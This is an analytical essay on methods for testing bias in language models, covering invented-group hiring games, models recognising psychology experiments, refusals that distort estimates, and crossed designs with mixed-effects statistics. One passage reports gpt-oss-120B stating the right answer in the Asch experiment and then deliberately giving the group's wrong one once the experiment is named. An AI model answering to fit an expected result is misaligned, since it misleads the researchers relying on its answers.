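To calculate it, Wu and colleagues take a group's job shares in two games, $p$ and $q$, and measure how far apart they are:

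$$D(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the group got the same mix of jobs in both games and 1 if the two mixes had no class in common. The score is its average over all pairs of games and all four groups.

In an idealised model that gives each group one class of job per game, $D$ is 0 if the class stays the same and 1 if it changes. If the model picks each group's class at random, the class changes in three quarters of the pairs and the score is 0.75. The score is lower when separation is incomplete, because two mixed sets of jobs overlap.

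The models averaged 0.52 and the people 0.47. These averages don't show that either did better, because the people separated the groups much less. A player who hired evenly in every game would score low without having any associations, so the score is informative only alongside the stratification index.

A better comparison comes from a version of the game with real groups. Wu and colleagues replaced the villages with "White", "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian", and chose jobs that people associate with each of them, such as software engineer for Asian applicants and landscaper for Hispanic ones. Stratification was again high, at 1.21 to 1.52, but now the pattern repeated itself:

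| Model | Variation, invented groups | Variation, real groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, immediate answer | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning first | 0.60 | 0.30 |

This is good evidence that the measure can detect associations and that these two models had few associations with the invented names. The comparison would be cleaner if the jobs had stayed the same, because choosing jobs with stronger stereotypes could have caused part of the drop.

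### The exception: Claude Sonnet 4

When Claude Sonnet 4 answered immediately, its score on invented groups was 0.30, equal to the highest score for real groups. In the idealised case, a score of 0.30 would mean a group kept the same class of job in 70% of pairs of games. When the model reasoned first, its score on invented groups was 0.61. The names were identical in both conditions, so reasoning must have weakened whatever made its choices repeat.

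Wu and colleagues also tested the names without any feedback. They gave each model a single vacancy and no history, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs, and calculated one stratification index from all 400 choices. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest index, 0.234, when it answered immediately. They conclude that no model started with a link between names and jobs, because every index was below the 0.25 for random hiring.

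But that 0.25 appears to come from games of 40 rounds, and chance produces less unevenness in a larger sample. For $n$ random hires per group over four classes, the expected index is approximately

$$\frac{4-1}{2n\ln 2},$$

which is about 0.22 for ten hires and 0.02 for a hundred. If the 400 choices were spread evenly over the four groups, Claude's 0.234 would be about ten times what chance gives. Qwen 2.5 72B (0.190), Llama 4 Maverick (0.142) and GPT-4o (0.104) would also be well above chance when they answered immediately. A model that rarely chose one of the groups would have a higher chance level, so this correction is rough. It does mean that the test can't rule out initial associations.

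An initial lean of 0.234 is small next to a final index of 1.79, but the game can magnify it. A model may be slightly more likely to try a Tufa first in a doctor's job. That Tufa will usually succeed, and a model that tends to repeat successful choices is then more likely to pick Tufas for such jobs again. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 has both a weak initial link and a strongly repeated pattern.

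The association might come from the order of the villages rather than their names. The published prompts always list the villages as Tufa, Aima, Reku, Weki, and the instructions list the jobs class by class, with lawyers and bankers first. A model that matched the first village with the first line of jobs would produce the same pattern in every game, whatever the villages were called. Shuffling the names among the four positions would distinguish the two explanations.

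OpenAI's o3 may also have repeated its job assignments to some extent. It gave the groups almost entirely separate jobs, so if chance had decided which jobs each group got, its variation should have been well above 0.48.

### How a made-up word can mean something

Invented names can resemble real ones, and some are real words, such as Tufa, a kind of limestone. Even an unfamiliar name consists of tokens that also occur in other words, so the model always has some information to use, even if only the name's sound or ending. Invented names can also differ in token count, as Nayeem and Rafiei found real first names do.

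In a second setting, Wu and colleagues used the names of four real but very small peoples of Siberia and the Caucasus, the Taz, Udi, Ket and Tofa, whose populations range from under 300 to under 8,000. Models had to place refugees from these groups in Canadian cities. Variation ranged from 0.43 to 0.59, so these names worked about as well as the invented ones. Using such small groups limits how much text about them can be in a model's training data, but their names can still resemble other words.

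Even a perfectly invented name can pick up associations once it is published. The four villages now appear in psychology papers, research on language models and news coverage, usually alongside an account of who became a doctor and who became a janitor. A model trained on those texts could already associate Tufas with particular jobs. Using new names in every study would avoid this. Drawing new names at random for every game would also turn any effect of their resemblance to real words into noise.

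Neither measure detects a general preference for one group, because both measure how a group's own hires divide among the job classes. A model that gave Tufas 30 of the 40 jobs, spread evenly over the classes, would have a large general preference for Tufas that neither measure is designed to show. In terms of the two made-up models from earlier, the measures capture the link between jobs and groups, $k$, but not the general preference, $g$.

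### Only the groups were invented

The invented names in Toma City remove the link between jobs and particular groups, but the jobs are all real. A model can generalize a good result from doctors to veterinarians because its training text describes the two jobs as similar, so associations with occupations still affect which jobs a group ends up with.

The models may not have used what they know about the jobs at all. The instructions print the four classes on separate lines, so a model could have grouped "doctor" with "veterinarian" only because they share a line. A version of the game that lists the 20 jobs in random order would test this.

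In a third setting, Wu and colleagues nearly removed occupations. Models assigned conscripts from the four invented groups to numbered military camps, such as Camp 417. Each of four branches had five camps. The only clues to status were slight ones in the branch names ("Signals Division", "Logistics Corps"). Average stratification was 1.26, compared with 1.13 in the refugee setting and 1.39 in the job setting. Models can therefore separate groups without familiar occupations. The refugee and camp settings also dropped the points, so the pattern doesn't depend on game-like rewards.

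### Is the sorting a stereotype?

The models treated applicants unequally, because an applicant's village decided what work they could get. This harmed only the applicants. Every choice had the same 90% chance of success, so repeating an earlier choice did not hurt the model or the mayor, and a sceptic could say on those grounds that the models did nothing wrong. Whether the model also came to believe something false about the groups is a separate question from whether it treated them unequally.

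Stratification fell when Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10% for everyone, so that most first attempts failed and the model had a reason to try other groups. GPT-4o with immediate answers and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning went below the level of random hiring. The names were the same as before, so associations with them can't have been the main cause of the earlier stratification in those two models. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned first but stayed at 1.23 when it answered immediately, although it had few successes to repeat. When answering immediately, it may have been copying its own earlier choices, or following an association with the names or their order.

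With more realistic success rates, the result was in between. Wu and colleagues based these rates on GPT-4o's estimates of what share of the population could succeed in each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%. The model scored 0.82 when it answered immediately and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

A more direct test of the models' beliefs used groups that differed. Each group succeeded 90% of the time in one class of job, and 85%, 80% and 75% of the time in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick the group most likely to succeed in a given job. They picked the best group 26.3% of the time and the worst 23.3%, where guessing would give 25% for each. Doubling the number of rounds made no difference.

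Wu and colleagues conclude that early feedback misled the models too much for them to learn the truth. But four groups and four classes make 16 combinations, so even a player who explored evenly would see each combination only two or three times in 40 rounds, and five times in 80. Nobody could reliably tell 90% from 75% with so few results. The experiment shows that the models named a group with no good basis, but it is weak evidence that better exploration would have helped them.

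Other information about the applicants reduced the separation. In the refugee setting, adding each person's age lowered the index by 0.43 on average, adding education lowered it by 0.59, and adding both lowered it by 0.70. Wu and colleagues also tested details that shouldn't matter. Hair colour lowered the index by 0.25, the shape of a tattoo by 0.44, and both together by 0.42. They say that models respond to how relevant a detail is. That fits most of the figures, but a tattoo's shape reduced separation as much as age did, so some of the effect probably comes from giving the model anything else to sort by. Résumés contain far more than two details, so models would probably separate groups less when given full applications than when given only group labels.

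The most effective remedy was changing the goal to give the model an extra point for the first hire from a group in a class of jobs, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Nearly every model except Gemini then separated the groups less than random hiring would. Asking for fair decisions, or describing the town as one that values diversity, worked less well. The result fits a habit of repeating whatever worked before, since a small bonus would be unlikely to remove firm stereotypes about Tufas so completely.

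### When the model recognises the experiment

Thousands of textbooks and articles describe psychology's classic experiments and how the participants behaved, so a model may recognise the set-up and give the famous result. Bose (2026) tested this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* by running five such experiments in both a textbook version and a version with invented content, each with and without the experiment's name in the prompt.

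The clearest case is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant hears several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. Three models almost never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Naming it barely changed the two Llama models' answers, but gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then gave the wrong answer 83.3% of the time. In some replies, it stated the right answer and then deliberately gave the group's instead. When invented symbols replaced the lines, naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's rate of wrong answers only to 39.2%.

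Invented content doesn't always weaken this effect. In another experiment, people choose differently depending on whether a prompt describes the same options as gains or as losses. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the difference for gpt-oss-120B was about 2 percentage points with both the textbook story and an invented one. Naming it raised the difference to 62 points for the textbook story and 79 for the invented one. A model can apparently learn what an experiment is supposed to show and apply it to material it has never seen. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the larger figure for invented content may be specific to that scenario.

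The hiring game resembles the unnamed condition because its prompt never mentions stereotypes or psychology. It also still produced separation after Wu and colleagues changed the setting and, for the refugees, the names. Both facts count against the idea that models were reproducing a study from their training data. They don't rule it out, because Bose did not test whether a model can recognise an experiment from its structure alone.

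A third experiment suggests that invented material may also make a rational response look like bias. In tests of anchoring, people who first see an arbitrary number give estimates closer to that number. When gpt-oss-120B estimated real quantities, the number had no effect. When the quantities concerned invented commodities, the model moved its estimate 90% to 101% of the way to the number. For people, the figure is about 49%. Bose points out that the model's response could be rational, because the number was the only information in the prompt.

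Inventing groups such as the Tufas and Wekis removes the model's knowledge as well as its associations. Without that knowledge, the model may rely heavily on the first result it receives. For a real group, its response would also depend on what it had already learned, accurate or not. The difference between tests with invented groups and tests with real groups therefore does not isolate the effect of the associations.

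### When the model refuses

Tests of group bias require behavior that models are often post-trained to avoid. Bose found this with the minimal-group experiment, in which people divide points between members of their own group and another, with the groups based on something trivial. The textbook version groups people by whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, while the invented version uses a coin flip to assign them to groups with nonsense names. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points, in 160 trials per condition.

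| Groups | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---:|---:|
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Nonsense names, coin flip | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Naming the experiment made refusals less common for the fictional groups and more common for the painters. Bose suggests that the name made the fictional groups look like part of a harmless exercise, but that it may have made the painters' case look more like real discrimination. The changes are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain why they went in opposite directions, but they come from a single model.

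These refusals matter because a test can score only the answers it gets. With the experiment named and the painters as groups, the model favoured its own group by 0.215 to 0.248 of the points, depending on the instructions. Take 0.23 as a rough figure for the 76.2% of trials that produced an answer. If the model would have split the points evenly in all the refused trials, the true average would be

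$$0.762 \times 0.23 \approx 0.18.$$

If the model had given everything to its own group in the trials it refused, its average would be $0.18 + 0.238 \approx 0.41$, compared with about 0.35 for people. Whether the model looks more or less biased than people therefore depends only on how the refusals are counted.

A one-sentence description of the model's personality cut refusals to between 0% and 4.4%, whether it described the model as warm and cooperative or as sceptical and independent. A tester who adds such a description to get more answers would then be comparing different shares of the model's possible answers. The description can also change the answers themselves, as favouritism fell to about 0.08 under the sceptical one.

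Refusals are easy to miss, and they can leave gaps in the results. Bose's software first counted them as unreadable answers because the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the software searched for a straight one. In the hiring game, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when Wu and colleagues told it that it valued equality and fairness, so the effect of that instruction on its hiring is unknown.

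### Favouring one's own invented group

The model is an outsider in the hiring game, but other tests put it in one of the groups. In those tests, the result depends heavily on whether the model has to give something up to be generous. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models by dividing eight copies of a model into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. Chen swapped the names from one simulated society to the next, which is simpler than finding meaningless words and keeps an association with "Gold" from favouring the same side every time.

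Each copy had ten points to divide between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version it could keep none of the points, and in a second it could keep as many as it liked. Chen found that every published minimal-group study of language models had used a task like the first. The table shows how many more points the model gave its own group because of the label alone, before any contact between the groups.

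| Model | Giving is free | Giving has a cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Among the twelve OpenAI models with a clear label effect in the free version, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving had a cost. Chen concludes that the large effect in earlier work came mostly from the free task. Deleting the sentence that told the model it would receive nothing reduced the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter.

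Favouritism declined by less than the raw points suggest, because a model that keeps four points has only six to give, which reduces the largest possible gap from 10 points to 6. In one version of the prompt with the option to keep points, the label effect was about 2.6 points, or 43% of the six points the model gave away.

The copies' history of play affected favouritism more than their group labels did. After ten rounds in which giving had a cost, the record of those rounds added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It also affected how they treated newcomers who had a group label but no history. Chen then wrote the histories instead of letting the models produce them. In all 15 models, favouritism almost disappeared when the record showed members treating both groups equally, and it reversed when the record showed a copy's own group favouring the other group.

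As in the hiring game, most of the models' bias came from events in the prompt. Both experiments also show that a neutral first answer is poor evidence of what a model will do later. GPT-6 Astra split its points five and five in 590 of 592 replies after ordinary rounds of play, but it responded strongly to a written history of hostile groups.

Training-data associations can still enter through the ordinary words around the invented names. When Chen replaced "group" with "team", the label effect in the free version rose to the maximum of 10 points for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Text about teams often describes people who want their own side to win. Wording the whole prompt more plainly reduced the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini from 3.77 points to −0.10 when giving had a cost. The names were arbitrary throughout, so these changes must have come from the rest of the prompt.

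### Invented job titles

A search found no bias tests that use invented job titles. The tests with numbered army camps come closest, but they measure where a model sends people, not which gender it associates with a job.

An occupation test could easily use a made-up title, for example by having a model continue "The dravitor said that" with "he" or "she". Since no one has written about dravitors, the answer couldn't reflect how often the word appears near either pronoun. It would still reflect how common each pronoun is overall, and perhaps the ending that "dravitor" shares with "doctor" and "janitor". Describing what a dravitor does would make the sentence more natural, but words such as "repairs" or "comforts" have gender associations of their own.

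Such a title would be more useful for testing how readily a model forms a new stereotype. A tester could describe ten dravitors, seven women and three men, and repeatedly have the model write about an eleventh. If the model made the eleventh a woman 70% of the time, it would be matching the proportion in the prompt, which would be reasonable without other evidence. If it did so 95% of the time, it would be exaggerating a pattern that could only have come from the prompt. Repeating the test with seven men and three women would show whether the model generally favors one gender.

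Tests with invented job titles cannot show how a model treats a woman who applies for an engineering job, because they exclude the link the model has learned between engineers and men.

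## How can one experiment separate the effect of the words from the effect of the group?

An experiment can separate the effect of the words from the effect of the group by testing every combination of job, sentence and name, which is called a crossed design. If "nurse" moves a model's answers towards women in all of 50 different sentences, the wording of one sentence can't be the cause. The experiment also needs many names and many jobs, because a gap between two short lists of names may come from those particular names rather than from the groups. Even then, part of the gap may appear only for certain combinations of job and group, and neither the job nor the group explains that part alone.

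### Crossing jobs with sentences

OccuGender is an occupation test that crosses 40 jobs with 50 templates, which are prompts with a space for the job. Chen, Chithrra Raghuram and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, built it around a causal graph with four arrows:

*designer's intention → job*

*designer's intention → template*

*job → gender in the answer*

*template → gender in the answer*

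In many tests, the designer writes the stereotype and the sentence together. One StereoSet item describes a woman who is confident at something but afraid of "the boys club" in her industry. If a model continues it with "herself", the cause could be the words "confident" and "afraid", or just the "she" at the start of the sentence. The designer chose both with a woman in mind.

OccuGender breaks this connection by choosing jobs and templates independently and using every pair. The effect of job $j$ on the probability of gender $g$ is then an average over the templates:

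$$P(g \mid do(j)) \approx \frac{1}{50}\sum_{t=1}^{50} P(g \mid j, t).$$

The notation $do(j)$ means that the tester sets the job, instead of taking jobs from sentences where a writer chose to put them.

Independent jobs and templates are one of five requirements that the researchers set for a bias measure. The other four are:

- Data, not annotators' opinions, decide which jobs count as male or female. OccuGender takes 20 jobs from each end of the US labour statistics for 2021.
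- The model predicts gender from the job and not the job from gender, because a few words cover gender while a stereotype can take countless forms.
- The test covers explicit bias, such as a direct answer about a firefighter's gender, and implicit bias, such as continuing a story about a firefighter with "he".
- The model can give an answer that is neither male nor female.

In their comparison of benchmarks, the researchers say WinoBias meets the requirement for independent templates but not the one for objective labels. This is odd, since WinoBias also used labour statistics to sort its jobs.

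The experiment used five small open models, now several generations old, each in a pretrained version and a version further trained to follow instructions. For the male-typed jobs, the models gave male answers 73.5% to 100% of the probability on explicit prompts and 73.0% to 94.0% on implicit ones. For the female-typed jobs, they gave female answers 54.1% to 86.9% on explicit prompts and 55.3% to 87.2% on implicit ones. The actual workforce is 94.4% male in the male-typed jobs and 89.2% female in the female-typed jobs.

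Because the test includes both sets of jobs, we can use these figures to separate a general preference for men, $g$, from the link between jobs and genders, $k$, as we did for the two made-up models earlier. The table does this for the implicit prompts. The score for each set of jobs is the male share minus the female share, in percentage points.

| Model | $g$, pretrained | $g$, tuned | $k$, pretrained | $k$, tuned |
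|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 30 | 21 | 53 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | −3 | 46 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 8 | 58 | 77 |
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 5 | 61 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | −2 | 62 | 64 |

In all five families, the tuned version had a weaker general preference for men and a stronger link between jobs and genders. Judged only by its average over all 40 jobs, the tuned Llama 3 would have looked almost unbiased. A model that exactly matched the workforce would score 5 for $g$ and 84 for $k$, so only the tuned Gemma 7B had a stronger link than the labour market does. These results seem to conflict with those for OLMo 7B, whose match with its corpus weakened in post-training. But the models differ, and OccuGender uses only jobs at the two extremes, where a model can keep a strong link even if its ordering of the jobs in between has changed.

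OccuGender aims to measure the associations a job title has in the training data, and treats the template as the confound. The effect it measures for "nurse" therefore includes all of the word's associations, including its co-occurrence with "she" and correct knowledge about the workforce. That suits a test of occupational stereotypes but not a test for a general preference between men and women, because pairing every job with every template doesn't remove those associations.

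The average also depends on which templates go into it. In early trials, Chen, Chithrra Raghuram and colleagues found that sentences in the active voice, such as one about a person who "gave me suggestions", shifted answers towards men. Adding templates reduces this shift only if the new ones don't share it, and they might, because ChatGPT wrote all 50.

### Do artificial sentences give the same result as natural ones?

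A sentence written to fit any job or name can sound unnatural, and a model may respond differently to ordinary text. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested this objection with named entities, mainly politicians, countries and companies, but did not report results for jobs.

They wrote their synthetic sentences so that the text alone determines the right answer. In one, a country's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", which makes it not credible whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. For each entity $e$ and sentence $s$, they turned the model's probabilities for the possible labels into a score $r(e,s)$, which is higher for more favourable labels. They then standardised it:

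$$\delta(e,s) = \frac{r(e,s) - \mu_s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation for that sentence over all entities. Subtracting the mean removes whatever the sentence does to every entity alike. The average of $\delta$ over all the sentences is the entity's bias score.

The researchers took natural sentences from news text, tweets, financial news and fact-checked statements, and replaced the entity in each with a placeholder. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite details that could confound the result, such as gender or place. They then put the same entities into the natural and the synthetic sentences and correlated the two sets of bias scores.

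For the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B, the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.98 across all datasets and three languages. Across seven models, they ranged from 0.57 to 0.98. The lowest was for Aya 32B on fact-checked statements in English.

This is good evidence that entities rank in much the same order on synthetic sentences as on natural ones. It is weaker evidence about the size of the bias, because doubling every synthetic score would not change the correlation. The natural sentences also no longer contained their original entities, so the check covers natural wording but not the contexts in which each entity usually appears. An occupation test would need its own check, using real sentences about nurses and engineers with the job masked.

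The standardised score compares each entity with the average entity, so a model that rated all of them too harshly would show no bias. Averaging over tasks can also hide large differences between them. Israel's mean score was +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 when the models judged breaches of international law.

### Estimating several attributes of a name at once

A tester can put any job into any template, but can't change how common a name like "Emily" is or which gender it suggests. One solution is to match names on everything except the group. Another is to let the attributes vary and use a regression to estimate each one's effect. Bhetwal and colleagues did this and found that gender, age and popularity affected five models' choices more than ethnicity did.

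They used a mixed-effects model. Its fixed effects are the factors under study, and its random effects allow for differences between the particular items that happen to be in the sample. For a prompt that offers name 1 and then name 2, their model has roughly this form:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{name 2})}{P(\text{name 1})} = b + \sum_a \big[\beta_a(x_{a2}-x_{a1}) + \gamma_a(x_{a2}+x_{a1})\big] + u_s.$$

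Here $x_{a1}$ and $x_{a2}$ are the values of attribute $a$, such as popularity, for the two names. The coefficient $\beta_a$ is the attribute's contribution to the choice, and $\gamma_a$ lets the attribute change how strongly the model favors one position. The last term, $u_s$, is specific to the sentence.

The constant $b$ measures the preference for a position when the other terms are zero, and was larger than any attribute's contribution. The five models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second. Bhetwal and colleagues randomised the order, so this preference couldn't favour one group on average.

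Bhetwal and colleagues designed their name pairs to separate gender from age. Half the pairs had the same gender but came from different decades, and half had different genders but came from the same decade. The researchers did not balance popularity and ethnicity this way, so only the regression separates those two, and it can adjust only for attributes it includes. If popular names also suggest a higher social class, the coefficient for popularity contains some of the effect of class. Bhetwal and colleagues therefore call this part of their analysis observational.

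The paper describes a statistical term for sentences but none for individual names. Each model's 60,000 answers came from 2,000 pairs of names, with each pair used in 30 sentences. If a model favors "Jason", the 30 answers for a pair containing that name mostly reflect that preference. An analysis that counts them as 30 separate pieces of evidence about men's names will overstate its precision.

### Names and jobs are samples

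Psychologists have known about this mistake for decades. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised researchers who tested a few words and drew conclusions about language in general. They treated their participants, but not their words, as a sample from a larger population. In a summary on his Stanford University page, Clark calls the resulting claims "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

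Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) give an example from brain imaging in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*. A study might find that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Researchers can conclude that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs only if their analysis accounts for how much nouns differ from one another and how much verbs do. Similarly, if a model scores Emily and Anne above Lakisha and Keisha, the difference does not necessarily show a preference for White women over Black women.

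The cost of using too few names is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model's average scores for different names within a group have a standard deviation of $\sigma_n$, and that repeated answers for the same name vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. With $n$ names per group and $m$ prompts per name, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_n^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{nm}}.$$

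Adding prompts shrinks only the second term, so the standard error cannot fall below the first. If names vary by 6 points, the first term is $6\sqrt{2/2} = 6$ points with two names per group and $6\sqrt{2/40} \approx 1.3$ points with 40.

With 4,000 answers and a $\sigma_e$ of 10 points, the standard error of the gap between groups is 6.0 points if each group has two names with 1,000 prompts per name, and 1.4 points if each group has 40 names with 50 prompts per name. An analysis that ignored the names would report a standard error of about 0.3 points for the two-name design. A gap of 6 points, which chance could easily produce with two names per group, would then look like overwhelming evidence of bias.

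Simulations show the same danger. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that in extreme cases the usual tests gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which would turn a 5% risk into at least 50%. Westfall and colleagues found that when stimuli differed moderately, allowing for those differences cut the standardised effect by an average of 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. Adding participants made the problem worse because it made results from the same few stimuli look more certain.

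Some hiring tests already use enough names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of ethnicity and gender. The same reasoning applies to other items, such as benchmark questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treated questions as a sample when comparing six models, and this changed which claims about the models' ranking were credible.

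The 6 points above are invented, and how much scores really vary between names depends on the model and the task. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* and estimated that the standard deviation between name pairs (first name plus surname) was only 0.004 standard deviations of the score. With so little variation, even a short list of names would be enough, but a tester can find this out only by using many names, as they did with 40.

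### Two crossed hiring tests

Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 applicant profiles from AgentFairBench for each of hiring, lending and medical triage, and combined each profile with all 40 name pairs. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Vohra and Ravikiran's most useful result for test designers came from a mistake they made when rerunning part of the hiring test. They used new instructions to check whether wording mattered, but included only some of the combinations. One version seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 compared with White names. However, the Black names had been paired with weaker applications. Under the original wording, where quality could be compared directly, those applications averaged 2.96 on a five-point scale, against 3.39 for the applications with White names.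 When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect was −0.01. A test can therefore lose the benefit of crossing if it drops combinations without keeping the groups balanced.

They also planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see what the test could detect. The test recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 and 0.19 of a planted 0.25, but couldn't distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. Without such a check, a null result could mean either that a model is fair or that the test is too weak to detect bias.

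*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) also crossed names with jobs. Five models scored 60 Japanese-style résumés under 12 women's and 12 men's names, for the roles of doctor, nurse, finance manager and secretary. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the advantage appeared in all four roles. It was smallest for nurses and largest for secretaries, though both jobs are female-typed. Job stereotypes would have favored women for those two jobs and men for the other two, so the result looks much more like a general preference for women.

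The analysis allows for differences between résumés, models and pairs of names, and adjusts for name length, since Japanese women's names tend to be shorter. But the two names in each pair have only a shared intercept, which lets the average score vary between pairs but assumes the same gender gap in all of them. If some pairs have much larger gaps than others, the reported range of 0.121 to 0.203 is too narrow for names in general.

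### A plan for one test

A single hiring test could pair both real and invented jobs with both names and explicit labels. Each prompt would describe a vacancy and an applicant who has the required qualification and five years' experience in that job, and the model would score the applicant from 0 to 100. This description works as well for a made-up title such as "dravitor" as it does for "engineer".

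The test would use 20 male-typed jobs, 20 female-typed jobs and 20 invented ones. It would signal gender with 40 women's names and 40 men's names from one ethnic group, matched on frequency and token count where possible. It would also use ten phrasings each of "the applicant is a woman" and "the applicant is a man", because any one phrasing is only a sample of the possible wordings. Another version would not mention gender. With 20 templates, testing every combination would take $60 \times 101 \times 20 = 121{,}200$ prompts per model.

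In each comparison below, the gap is the average score for men minus the average score for women.

| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Gap with labels, invented jobs | Preference for one gender when the title has no learned link to either |
| Half the difference between the gaps for male-typed and female-typed jobs | Link between jobs and genders, $k$ |
| Half the sum of those two gaps | General preference in real jobs, $g$ |
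| Gap with names minus gap with labels, same jobs | How clearly the names signal gender, plus everything else they suggest |
| Each gender against the version with no gender | Whether the model marks one gender down or the other up |
| Spread between names of the same gender | Effect of individual names, and so the standard error |

The analysis needs random effects for names, label phrasings, jobs and templates, and must let the gender gap vary from job to job. If the gap has a standard deviation of 4 points across jobs of the same type, the standard error of $k$ is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 4\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.6$ points with 20 jobs per type, but at least 2 points with only two, which is half the size of the link in the example that follows.

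Suppose the test produces these invented gaps:

| Signal of gender | Male-typed jobs | Female-typed jobs | Invented jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Label | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| Name | +5 | −3 | +1 |

With labels, $g$ is −1, so the model slightly favours women in general, and $k$ is 4, so it links jobs with genders fairly strongly. The invented jobs also give −1. Names move every gap 2 points towards men, which suggests that the men's names carry some other advantage. The contributions add together, so a tester can report each one separately.

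### Why the parts may not add up

Now suppose the gap for labels and invented jobs is −6 instead of −1. The general preference is then 1 point in favour of women for real jobs and 6 points for invented ones. The model may rely more on gender when it has no information about a job, or the strange title may make it respond as if the prompt were a fairness test. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, so we no longer have a single general preference to subtract from the results for real jobs.

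The group and the cue that signals it often seem to interact. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* measured how various cues changed models' advice on health, pay and law, compared with the same question without a cue. The changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same. Within the same group, the changes from different types of cue correlated at only about 0.66, so the type of cue mattered more than the group. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some cues and White users with others. One possible reason, given in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), is that explicit labels trigger stereotypes more readily because training text ties them more directly to claims about groups. If so, $k$ would be larger with labels than with names.

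The stereotype is itself an interaction, which is a deeper obstacle to dividing a result into "association" and "bias". Consider these average scores from another invented model:

| Applicant | Dravitor | Engineer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Man | 70 | 78 |
| Woman | 70 | 70 |

When the job is engineer, the female applicant scores 8 points lower than the male applicant. The gap disappears if the tester replaces "engineer" with the invented word "dravitor" or hides the applicant's gender. The tester could correctly attribute all 8 points to the learned link between engineering and men, or all 8 to unequal treatment of women. Splitting the gap into 5 points of association and 3 of bias would be meaningless, because neither produces a gap without the other.

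Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale. Suppose men's odds of an interview are twice women's in two jobs. In a selective job where 10% of women get an interview, 18% of men do. In a less selective job where 40% of women get an interview, 57% of men do. The gap is 8 percentage points in the first job and 17 in the second, so the bias looks stronger in the second even though the odds ratio is the same. Percentage points suit a tester who wants to know how many women lose interviews, while odds suit one who wants to know whether gender carries the same weight in the model's decisions for both jobs. The tester has to choose the scale before seeing the data, because afterwards they could pick whichever one gives the answer they prefer.
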